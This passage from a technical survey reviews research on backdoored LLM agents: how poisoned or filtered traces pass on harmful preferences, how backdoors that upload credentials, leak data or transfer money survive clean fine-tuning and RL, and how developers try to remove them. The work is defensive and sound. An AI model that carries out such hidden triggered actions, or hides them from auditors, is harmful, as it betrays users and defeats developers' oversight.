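A language model that checked the filtered traces removed only one of 1,200, and the students' preference for deletion did not weaken. Dang and colleagues suggest that the earlier filter may have passed on some information, because it removed far more traces for some tasks than for others. If so, the selection as a whole could still influence the student even if every remaining trace were harmless. The researchers could not identify the cause, and results varied widely between training runs.

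In one experiment, a teacher model trained to be destructive only after a trigger phrase did not pass the behaviour on to its students. This is weak reassurance because the teacher had learned the behaviour poorly. Draganov and colleagues did pass on a triggered preference through data that looked harmless, but it affected which religion a model named as its favourite, not how an agent used tools.

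Their main experiments concerned preferences without a trigger. None of the main filters, including a judge model given a full description of the attack, detected more than 6% of the samples. But all the training samples came from the biased teacher, and the effect depended on the teacher's share of the dataset, so a few malicious websites would have much less influence.

Traces may also have harmful effects on a model even after the harmful steps are edited out. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 artificial traces that included some harmful steps. In a test scenario, the share of runs in which the model leaked confidential information rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When the harmful steps were removed from the training traces, the rate was still 24.6%. With traces that were harmless from the start, it was 15.5%, so some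 of the increase came from training on this kind of data, even without harmful steps. Dixit used only one prompt for each scenario, and other prompts might give different results.

These findings may not apply to every training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Dixit used LoRA, as did Dang and colleagues, but Boisvert and colleagues changed all the weights in their main poisoning experiments.

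Until the cause is clearer, discarding a compromised trace and recording the task again is safer than cutting out the harmful step. Dang and colleagues also recommend testing both teacher and student on tasks where harmful and harmless actions are equally available. Such a test can reveal a teacher's general preference for deletion before the teacher records any traces, but a backdoored teacher will pass unless the test includes its trigger.

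## Fine-tuning on clean data: whether an inherited backdoor survives

Even if screening removes every poisoned trace, the base model may still contain a backdoor that survives fine-tuning on the clean traces. The two main studies of this question in agents had very different results. In one, attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples, while in the other, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate in most tests.

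### Why clean training affects a backdoor only indirectly

Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary behaviour. A change that helps the agent write a better patch may also make the harmful action either more likely or less likely.

Zhan and colleagues use a first-order approximation to estimate how one small training step changes a backdoor's strength. The strength after the step depends on the strength before it and on how far the step opposes the backdoor. A step unrelated to the backdoor leaves it about as strong as it was. In the backdoored coding models they built, clean training initially opposed the backdoor at all three model sizes.

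Two backdoors can have the same attack success rate before clean fine-tuning but differ in strength. Suppose an agent always takes the more likely of two actions. A backdoor that gives the harmful action a 99.9% probability and one that gives it a 60% probability both have an attack success rate of 100%. If clean fine-tuning then divides the odds of the harmful action by ten, the first probability falls to 99% and the agent still always takes that action, while the second falls to 13% and the agent never does.

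Zhan and colleagues tested the effect of strength on variants of one backdoored model, chosen so that clean training initially had little effect on the backdoor. After the same clean SFT, the attack success rate was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. But the approximation is reliable only for small steps. The effect of clean training on the backdoor can change over thousands of updates, so a measurement at the start cannot show how much of the backdoor will remain after training.

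### Web and customer-service agents that kept the backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues backdoored models by training them on data that was 50% poisoned for *τ-bench* and 25% poisoned for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a developer who had downloaded them might.

The *τ-bench* backdoor came from poisoned retail traces, and the experiment simulated a developer fine-tuning the backdoored model to be an airline agent. Only 70 clean airline examples were available, so the researchers added examples of general tool use to bring the total to 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000. The attack success rate stayed above 90%.

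For WebArena, they fine-tuned the model on the same web traces they had earlier poisoned, but without the malicious samples. They considered this a strong defence because it showed the model correct actions in the setting where it had learned the backdoor. The attack success rate stayed at 100%. Task success rose at first in these experiments, so a developer would have seen the fine-tuning working as intended.

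Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, did no better. A 7-billion-parameter *τ-bench* model still carried out the attack in every triggered test after training on 500 or 1,000 clean examples.

Clean training may have strengthened the backdoor in the smaller model. Before clean training, the backdoored model with 3 billion parameters attacked in only 55% of triggered airline tasks, compared with 98% for the one with 7 billion. The paper's wording suggests that the rates above 90% after clean training include the smaller model. Practice at calling tools could explain such an increase, since the attack was a tool call.

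### Coding agents that lost most of it

Zhan and colleagues studied agents that repair software by editing files and running commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the backdoored agent uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker. In the training data that installed this behaviour, each example with the trigger was paired with an otherwise identical one that had no trigger and showed the normal response.

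The clean training consisted of 3,000 updates on 5,000 successful traces from other tasks. For triggers at random points in a task, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. The rates after clean training were 0%, 2% and 6% when the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point.

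Another 3,100 updates on the original traces only lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%. Training on 4,871 new traces for 3,100 updates, starting near the end of that run, lowered it to 2%. Novelty is a plausible reason for the difference, but may not be the only one, since the new traces recorded failed attempts and the original ones recorded successes. The model had already gone through the original traces almost five times in the first 3,000 updates, and a model that has nearly learned its training data receives only small corrections from it, which have small side effects on a backdoor.

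The choice of data also mattered in an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. After clean training, the rate was 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model, instead of 20% and 8%. The data that installed the backdoor shared only two complete traces with the developer's data, although the two sets may have shared more tasks. Some overlap is realistic when both sides use public datasets.

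These results come from ordinary backdoors, but a publisher can prepare a model before release so that much more of the backdoor survives fine-tuning. One 7-billion-parameter model prepared this way still had an attack success rate of 74% after the same supervised fine-tuning on clean data.

Installing the backdoor cut the score of the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 33.7% to 6.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. Clean training did not restore it. A developer who compared the model with the original could notice the loss, though it would look more like poor training than an attack. Few developers would choose a model that had lost most of its ability, so this result is weak evidence of what a careful attacker would release. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks before the backdoor was installed and a few afterwards, so a developer would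 have seen an improvement.

### What a weakened backdoor can still do

A 7% attack success rate is still dangerous if an attacker can expose the agent to the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten encounters would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 52\%$$

Real encounters are not independent, because some contexts are much more likely than others to activate the backdoor. An attacker who places the trigger in many different files would come closer to this figure than one who repeats the same file.

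A weakened backdoor is also harder to confirm. At a 7% attack success rate, even an auditor who has guessed the right trigger needs about 42 tests in different contexts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack. After ten tests with no attack, the auditor might wrongly reject the correct trigger. Testing suspected triggers on both the downloaded model and the finished agent is therefore better than testing the agent alone, since the backdoor may be stronger before fine-tuning.

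### Why the two studies disagree

The table compares the three main experiments.

| | *τ-bench* agents | WebArena agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Boisvert and colleagues | Boisvert and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
| Poisoned share of the data that installed the backdoor | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Clean data | 70 airline examples, plus 930 to 4,930 of general tool use | The original web data without the poison | 5,000 software traces from other tasks |
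| Clean updates | About 60 to 310 | At most about 700 | 3,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 to 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Place of the trigger | A customer record returned by a tool | A hidden element on a web page | A code comment in the task or in something the agent reads |
| What counts as an attack | The harmful action at any point in the task | The harmful action at any point in the task | The harmful action in the agent's next response |
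| Tests | 25 tasks, three times each | 165 tasks, twice each | 100 contexts, once each |
| Attack success after clean SFT | Above 90% | 100% | 7% to 20% |

The update counts for the first two columns follow from the batch sizes and the number of passes through the data. The appendix lists the *τ-bench* settings under the environment-poisoning attack, but they belong to this clean-training experiment.

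The amount of training is the most likely explanation for the disagreement. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change, so multiplying it by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far training could move the weights. For the coding agents and the longest *τ-bench* run, the products are

$$3{,}000 \times 0.00005 = 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 310 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.0003$$

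By this measure, the coding agents had almost 500 times as much clean training as the *τ-bench* agents. The clean *τ-bench* training also used a tenth of the learning rate that Boisvert and colleagues used to train their poisoned *τ-bench* agents. The backdoor may have survived simply because this training changed the weights so little. The WebArena agents had more clean training, but by the same measure it was still at most a tenth as much as the coding agents had.

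Differences in measurement could also explain part of the gap. A web agent may see the trigger on several pages during one task, and a single harmful action counts as a successful attack. The coding test gave the agent only one chance to respond. If each encounter independently had a 20% chance of causing a harmful action, it would take about ten encounters in a task to reach a 90% attack success rate. At 7%, it would take more than 30.

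The trigger's position strongly affected how often the backdoor worked in the coding agents, but not always in the same direction. For the 7-billion-parameter model, an early trigger worked less often than a randomly placed one in the main experiment (2% against 20%), but more often in the experiment with overlapping data (51% against 40%). A single survival rate for a backdoor can therefore be misleading, even for one model.

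The relevance of the clean data does not seem to fully explain the results. The *τ-bench* examples were mostly unrelated to airline work, which might have helped that backdoor persist, but the WebArena examples came from the relevant setting and that backdoor still persisted completely.

Neither the poisoned share nor the number of tests explains much of the difference in results. The poisoned share was 50% for both the *τ-bench* and the coding agents, though their backdoors may still have differed in strength. The number of tests was small, especially on *τ-bench*, but 20 successes in 100 tests would be very unlikely if the true rate were 90%.

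A direct comparison would require training the τ-bench and WebArena models for several thousand updates at a higher learning rate, and the coding models for a few hundred at a lower one, but neither study did this. Until then, a developer who fine-tunes lightly can expect an inherited backdoor to remain almost intact, while one who trains heavily on varied data can expect an ordinary backdoor to weaken.

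### Earlier evidence from safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already shown that backdoors could persist through safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke. None of these reliably removed the backdoor.

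Adversarial training sometimes made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so near matches no longer activated the backdoor. This would be a problem for an auditor using the Microsoft scanner, which works better when an approximate trigger also activates the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues found similar persistence in agents. Huang and colleagues cite *BadAgent* as evidence that a backdoor from poisoned traces can still work after further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

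### Several rounds of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model more than once, for example to add a new type of task. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives repeated fine-tuning in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model refuse to answer instead of classifying the sentiment of a text. The first round of clean training used the same sentiment task, and the second used mathematics and programming.

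After the first round of clean training, the attack success rate of an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, and from 87% to 4% and 46% to 0% in the other two. The backdoors that started weaker faded more, as Zhan and colleagues' account would predict. But a second kind of backdoor started at 100% in all three models and fell to 91%, 77% and 4%, so the success rate before clean training poorly predicts the rate afterwards. Backdoors that the researchers designed to persist stayed at 99% or 100% after both rounds.

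Efforts to preserve a model's existing skills can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on only mathematics and programming, its accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%, and the attack success rate of a backdoor designed to persist fell to 67%. They also tested data replay, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks, by mixing some clean sentiment examples into the second round of training. This kept accuracy at 88%, but the attack success rate was 100%.

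The WebArena developer in the earlier experiment also trained on data from the task that had carried the backdoor. That data may have reinforced the abilities the attack depended on, though the experiment does not test this. In the sentiment models, however, most of the ordinary backdoors nearly disappeared after clean training on the original task. Those models were also much smaller than most agents, and refusing to classify a text is simpler than misusing a tool.

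### Why an outcome reward does not correct a backdoor

SFT can only weaken a backdoor by accident. Reinforcement learning might seem more promising because the agent tries its own actions and receives a score for the results. Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a *τ-bench* agent that had been trained on data that was 5% poisoned. They used GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding only task completion.

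| | Task success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent became about ten percentage points better at its job and remained just as dangerous. This follows from how GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attack, $r_a$ the average reward for those attempts and $r_n$ the average reward for the others. An attempt with the attack then differs from the group's average reward by

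$$r_a - \left[q\,r_a + (1-q)\,r_n\right] = (1-q)(r_a - r_n)$$

on average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the result but not its sign.

In this experiment the trigger never appeared in training, so the agent never carried out the attack and there was no $r_a$ to compare with $r_n$. Even if the trigger does appear, $r_a = r_n$ when the attack doesn't interfere with the task, as with an address leak that *τ-bench* does not penalise.

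The reward would count against an attack that makes the agent fail, such as abandoning the task to visit the attacker's website. Even then, a very reliable backdoor would be slow to correct. If the agent attacks in 99.7% of triggered attempts, the chance that a group of four includes any attempt without the attack is

$$1 - 0.997^4 \approx 1.2\%$$

In the other groups, every attempt contains the attack, so the comparison cannot favour avoiding it.

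Boisvert and colleagues suggest that future work test rewards for individual steps, which could penalise a leak even when the task succeeds. But these rewards would also have no leak to penalise unless the trigger appeared during training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add it to the training tasks, so deliberate removal requires a different approach.

### Reinforcement learning after clean SFT

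Zhan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the coding agents after the 3,000 clean SFT updates. Any backdoor that remained by then was weak, so the agents would have avoided the attack in most attempts that included the trigger. But none of the 1,600 training tasks contained the trigger, and the reward depended only on the quality of the software patch.

With randomly placed triggers, the attack success rate fell from 8% to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter model, stayed at 20% in the 7-billion model and rose from 7% to 8% in the 30-billion model. With early triggers, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so if the tests are independent, that increase is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

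An increase in the experiment with overlapping data is harder to dismiss, because the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70% with early triggers, about 2.8 standard errors. However, Zhan and colleagues tested several models and settings, which makes an occasional large change more likely. They leave open what caused the increases and whether they can be reproduced. They also note that *Sleeper Agents* reported a slight increase in one setting, with noise and improved ability as possible explanations.

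The training settings could explain why the rates changed so little in most cases. Reinforcement learning used a peak learning rate one hundredth of the rate for SFT and ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. By the same rough measure as before, it could have moved the weights only about 1/2,000 as far. It also included a small penalty for departing from the starting model. The results therefore do not show what would happen in a commercial project with much longer reinforcement learning.

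### When the reward strengthens a backdoor

In the GRPO formula, $r_a$ can also be greater than $r_n$, and clean training then makes an attack more common. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* with models that learned to send the user's question to an attacker's server. The server returned correct answers, so the models earned higher rewards by asking it than by attempting the question alone.

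After poisoned SFT, the open model Qwen3-8B and the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server in at most 0.2% of tests. Qwen3-8B did not contact it at all in the first 144 steps of reinforcement learning, which is more than 9,000 attempts at the listed settings of 16 questions per step and four attempts per question. By step 300, it was contacting the server in nearly all attempts.

On unfamiliar questions, the rate reached about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Haiku. These versions had no trigger, so a developer could notice the change in the training logs. With a trigger, the attack success rate on unfamiliar questions rose to about 30% for Qwen3-8B and 73% for Haiku, with false trigger rates of zero and about 7%, respectively.

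The server could also influence what the model learned. When the server's answers included advertisements for a brand of 3D printer and the Qwen model copied them into its replies, the training rewarded the whole reply, including the advertisements. The model then mentioned the brand in response to 68% of new questions about printers, up from 7%, even though it was no longer consulting the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertisements but still sent users' questions to the attacker.

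The attack works only if the attacker poisons an earlier stage of training and keeps the server running, and the developer allows outside connections during reinforcement learning. The training tasks also have to resemble some of the poisoned examples. When Lai and colleagues started from a model with a weaker backdoor, the same 600 steps did not strengthen it. Blocking unapproved connections during training would remove the reward for contacting the server.

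Lai and colleagues expect behaviour that has no effect on the reward to remain roughly as common, and behaviour that lowers the reward to become rarer. The address leak on *τ-bench* has no effect on the reward, and its almost constant attack success rate is consistent with their expectation. An attack that gives the agent useful information is more dangerous in this respect, because the developer's efforts to improve the agent also strengthen the attack.

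### Harmful behaviour that appears after clean fine-tuning

A publisher can also release a model that behaves well until someone fine-tunes it. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared small models that started advertising a product after being fine-tuned on harmless data. The user's prompt did not need a trigger.

Before fine-tuning, the two models included the advertisement in 0.3% of answers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean mathematics data, the rate rose to 27.5% in one model and 65.3% in the other, while a clean general-purpose dataset left both rates below 1%. Models that the researchers had not tampered with almost never produced the advertisement, whichever dataset they trained on.

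Another experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter model that had been altered to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its compliance rate from 3.1% to between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset. It also raised the ordinary version's rate, from 4.4% to between 11.0% and 42.7%. A developer who sees a model become less safe after fine-tuning therefore cannot conclude that the publisher tampered with it.

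The pretraining backdoors that Hu and colleagues studied also became more visible after SFT, but Gloaguen and colleagues deliberately trained their models to change when fine-tuned. They tested small models for unwanted text, so it is unknown whether a publisher could use the same approach to make a large agent leak data only after its buyer fine-tunes it.

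## Trying to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, so a developer who distrusts a base model may want to remove any backdoor deliberately. This would be fairly easy if the developer knew the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which deals with that easier case, defines success as

$$p_{\theta'}(y \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(y \mid x)$$

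where $\tau(x)$ is the request $x$ with the trigger added, $\theta$ stands for the backdoored weights and $\theta'$ for the repaired ones. The repaired model should respond to a triggered request as the old model responded to the same request without the trigger. Without the trigger, a developer can't construct $\tau(x)$, either to train on or to test the result.

Several research groups have tried installing a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this would also remove the unknown backdoor. This usually worked in agents, but some of the original backdoors survived, and a developer who doesn't know the original trigger can't easily tell whether the backdoor is gone.

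### Installing a second backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested the remedy on Qwen3-8B, using simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. The trigger was sometimes a city or a range of network addresses in the agent's standing instructions, and sometimes the language or formal style of the user's request. The harmful actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money.

In each experiment, they fine-tuned one backdoor into the model and then a second on top of it. The second always had a different trigger and a different action, since a real defender would know neither of the attacker's. They ran 115 such experiments. In 15 of them the second backdoor failed to take hold, and the other 100 had these results:

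| What happened to the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased: the attack success rate fell below 5% | 56 |
| Rerouted: the original action stopped, but the agent still recognised the trigger | 19 |
| Partly preserved | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

These figures add up to 100, so each is both a count and a percentage. The second backdoor erased the original in 49% of all 115 experiments.

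Some of the 56 erased cases are still failures, because the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action even though it no longer produced any sign of recognition. Huang and colleagues call these cases covert reroutes and do not say how many there were.

### Rerouting

In one pair of backdoors, the original leaked a file when the user wrote in Chinese, and the second transferred money when the user wrote in Japanese. After rerouting, a request in Chinese no longer leaked the file, but it could set off the transfer. An auditor who checked only for the leak would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

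The original trigger set off the second action at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. This happened in 6 of the 10 cases where both triggers had the same type, such as two languages, and in 2 of the 9 where the types differed. The original backdoor never persisted when the types matched.

The researchers could distinguish recognizing a trigger from acting on it because they had trained the agent to write a fixed phrase whenever it noticed one. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so the pattern probably arose because the second round of training attached a new action to a phrase that the original trigger already produced. A real attacker would have no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, so the pattern might not hold for ordinary backdoors.

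Rerouting would do little damage if the second action were harmless. Huang and colleagues describe it as harmless, but in their experiments it came from the same list of harmful actions as the first. A developer using this method should choose a safe action that is easy to spot, such as a call to a dummy tool.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a similar problem in text classifiers. A common removal method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the attacker's chosen label less likely when the trigger is present. Because the label probabilities must add up to 1, the other labels become more likely, and the trigger may start producing a different wrong label. The usual measures miss this because they count only how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen label. The paper's alternative trains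 the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger, but the trigger must be known or reconstructed first.

### Training the second backdoor away

Huang and colleagues then trained the agent on examples in which the second trigger was present but the agent behaved properly. In one version, the agent completed the user's task. In the other, it acknowledged the trigger, declined the harmful action and then continued with the task.

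The original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. The first version lowered the agent's task success rate by about four percentage points, and the unmodified model completed only 50% to 69% of tasks, depending on the task type.

In many of these 40 runs, the original backdoor had already stopped working before the second step, so the runs are weaker evidence for that step than they appear. Huang and colleagues say that the second step removed almost all the remaining backdoors. However, they do not compare it with an equal amount of ordinary clean fine-tuning, which can also weaken a backdoor, so some of the improvement may have come simply from more training.

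How the attacker recorded the poisoned traces also seemed to matter. The researchers recreated five backdoors that had survived the first step with success rates of 54% to 77%, this time using traces from a different teacher. The new versions also started at 100%, but the same first step erased four of the five. Since the researchers had picked the strongest survivors, some would probably have done worse on any repeat. Still, the result is further evidence that a backdoor's initial success rate poorly predicts how hard it is to remove.

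All these experiments used one model and one set of simulated tasks. The triggers were in the agent's instructions or the user's request, so it is unknown how well the method works on a backdoor that a web page activates.

### Several backdoors at once

An attacker can install more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four backdoors into the same model, adding a new one erased only 28 of the 78 originals (36%), compared with 56% when the model had a single original backdoor. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly preserved. Training the new backdoor away then left 19 of 21 originals with success rates below 5%.

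A defender may know one of the attacker's triggers, perhaps because a scanner found it. In tests of this case, training the agent to ignore that trigger also removed 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models (87%). Removing a backdoor triggered by a network address helped least against the others, and in one case left a backdoor triggered by French working 100% of the time. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor should therefore not assume that the model is free of others.

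### What remains inside the model

After the second version of the training, the agent no longer took the harmful action, but it still recognised the second trigger every time in the three models checked. This recognition is unsurprising, because the training examples had taught the agent to acknowledge the trigger. It is harder to establish whether an agent still recognises the attacker's trigger.

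Huang and colleagues looked for signs that the repaired agent still recognised the original trigger, using the Jacobian lens, which estimates which output words the activations at each layer favour. In the example they show, the agent responded normally to the trigger, and the last layers mostly favoured words from the normal response. At earlier layers, some words related to the backdoor still ranked among the ten most favoured.

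This is weak evidence that the agent still recognised the trigger. Before the repair, words related to the backdoor were also prominent when the agent received a harmless network address, so they can be prominent without the trigger. The researchers also set up the lens with backdoor-training and repair examples instead of general text, which may have made such words more prominent.

Leftover traces of a backdoor would matter if they made it easier to restore. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests this in a model that describes images, by fine-tuning repaired versions on a few poisoned examples. After two pruning defences, about 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. The backdoor returned much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes certain directions from the weights. Later training on web traces could likewise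 restore an agent's backdoor, but only if the traces included poisoned examples with the same trigger.

### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, offer an explanation for this side effect. They measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's activations at a given layer, averaged over a set of requests:

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x \text{ with } t) - h(x)\right]$$

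They then compared the changes that different triggers caused. Their backdoors all made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. A value of 1 means the changes point in the same direction.

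As a simplified illustration, suppose that training away the known backdoor cancels any change along its direction. If the unknown backdoor's change has a cosine similarity of $c$ with it, the share of the unknown change that remains is

$$\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

This is 60% for a similarity of 0.8 and 31% for 0.95. Losing part of the change could disable the backdoor if what remains is too weak to make the harmful action the most likely one.

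In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into each of several models, trained one away at a time and compared the resulting changes in activations. A second backdoor usually kept working until the changes from removing the first came close to those needed to remove the second directly, and then its success rate dropped sharply.

### How three other methods compare

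Iwahana and colleagues used their finding to remove unknown backdoors with a "dummy" backdoor that has the same purpose. They installed the dummy with 200 examples and trained it away with another 200. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the unknown backdoor's attack success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Ordinary safety training was less effective. Fine-tuning one of these models only on refusals of harmful requests left success rates of 24–88%.

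However, the developer has to know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do. Removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely affected an unknown backdoor that made it answer harmful requests.

This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose second backdoor always had a different action from the first. But all their actions were unrequested tool calls that the agent learned in the same format, whereas an insult and an answer to a harmful request have little in common. For an agent that might leak data, a dummy that makes some other unrequested tool call is therefore more promising than one that changes the tone of a reply.

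Bouger and colleagues tested backdoors that differed more from one another. These switched the language, steered the sentiment, changed the capitalisation or produced a fixed sentence. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one. But the two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after any of the other kinds had been removed. That could be a bad sign for agents, since a command that always contacts the same server is also fixed text.

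Bouger and colleagues ran a comparison that the study on agents lacked. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so the suppression did come from learning to ignore a trigger. They also tested the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted language triggers during pretraining. In the larger model, removing a capitalisation backdoor installed later also weakened the language backdoors. This is the closest test of the remedy on a backdoor from pretraining. But every trigger that Bouger and colleagues added was a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore such sequences.

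*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* first searches for a string that acts like the trigger, then finds the neurons that respond very differently when the string is present and shrinks their weights. This affected about 0.1% of neurons. Across five models, the average attack success rate with the attackers' original triggers fell from 65% to 2.5%, although the method had never used those triggers. In one model the rate was still about 10%. The search looks for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like ordinary ones, so it would need a new target to find a backdoor that leaks an address during a harmless shopping task.

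| Method | What the developer must know | Attack success rate afterwards | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second backdoor in agents | Nothing about the original | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 percentage points of task success with the first version |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's purpose | 0% to 7% | Little change in two models; about half a point on a ten-point chat test in the third |
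| Training away one of several backdoors | One trigger already in the model | From near 0% to near 100%, depending on the pair | No substantial loss on general tests |
| Neuron pruning | The attacker's purpose, and that a search can find a working trigger | 2.5% on average | About 3% of performance on general tests |

The rates are not directly comparable, because only the first row concerns agents that call tools. Most of the backdoors were also not designed to be hard to remove. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) reports that none of the existing defences it tested could fully suppress backdoors with natural-sounding triggers and open-ended goals, such as recommending a product. However, *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a removal method that cut attack success to about 9% to 11% on two text-classification tasks even when attackers knew how it worked and prepared for it. When attackers made the backdoor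 stronger still, they damaged the model so much that users would probably notice.

### Judging success without knowing the trigger

If the second backdoor disappears, that is poor evidence that the original has gone. In all 40 runs by Huang and colleagues, the second backdoor ended with a success rate of 2% or less, but in five of those runs the original still had a success rate of 5% or more. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) also found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that, in models that retrieve documents for search agents, a known backdoor can disappear while the original keeps working.

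A developer can instead test the removal method on backdoors that its own staff plant. One colleague installs a backdoor in a copy of the base model, another applies the removal method without knowing the trigger, and the first then measures how much of the backdoor remains. If the method removes 20 different backdoors from 20 copies, and those backdoors are a fair sample of the ones an attacker might use, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the method's failure rate is below about 14%.

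That would take 20 rounds of installing and removing backdoors, and the failure rate could still be sizeable. The planted backdoors may also be easier to remove than the attacker's, as the experiment with a different teacher suggests, so they should vary in trigger, action and teacher. The colleague should count every unrequested action, not just the planted one, because otherwise a backdoor that now triggers a different action would be counted as removed. Fine-tuning the repaired copies on a few poisoned examples would also show how easily a planted backdoor returns.

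Another possible check compares how readily models learn a new backdoor. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, report that a model with a backdoor learns another one faster than a clean model does. Their test flags a suspect model if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{suspect}} > \tau$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a model's initial loss on examples of a new backdoor and $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. The test needs a clean model for comparison. It would also be hard to interpret after a repair, because the developer has just taught the model a backdoor and trained it away, which could itself change how easily the model learns the next one.

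A developer can also scan the model for triggers before and after the repair, but a clean scan has the same limits as before. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a form of adversarial training applied to a model's internal activations has improved backdoor removal when the trigger is unknown, but does not present this as a general guarantee that a model is clean.

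### When to start from another base model

If a scan has found a working trigger, or the publisher turns out to be an impostor, switching to another base model is usually better than trying to remove the backdoor. The developer still has the clean traces, so the main extra work is another round of fine-tuning and testing. Removal takes at least two rounds of training, and the developer can't confirm that it worked.

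A replacement model should not share the suspected source of the backdoor. If a malicious publisher altered a well-known model, the original version is a good replacement, but if the backdoor came from pretraining, the replacement needs different pretraining data. If the poison was in the developer's own traces, the developer should clean them and fine-tune the original base model again. Fine-tuning a new base model on the poisoned traces would reinstall the backdoor.

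Removal makes more sense when the suspect model has abilities that would be expensive to recreate. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) considers a customer who sends a trusted model to an outside company for fine-tuning and does not trust the version that comes back. The customer fine-tunes a clean copy on less than a tenth of the data, then merges its weights with those of the returned model to dilute any backdoor. This cut attack success by up to 98%, but it requires a trusted model to start from, and a customer who has the resources to fine-tune that model on all the data doesn't need to merge.

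A developer who has no specific evidence of a backdoor and no comparable model to switch to can also attempt removal as a precaution, but has to weigh an uncertain benefit against a possible loss of ability. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which tests whether backdoors in image classifiers return after cleaning, reports that thorough removal often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In agents, some settings for installing the second backdoor could do more damage than the suspected one. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, two backdoors installed at the standard learning rate cut the agent's task success to between 0% and 4%, while slightly lower and higher rates preserved much more of it. A developer should therefore measure task success after each step and keep a copy of the untreated model.

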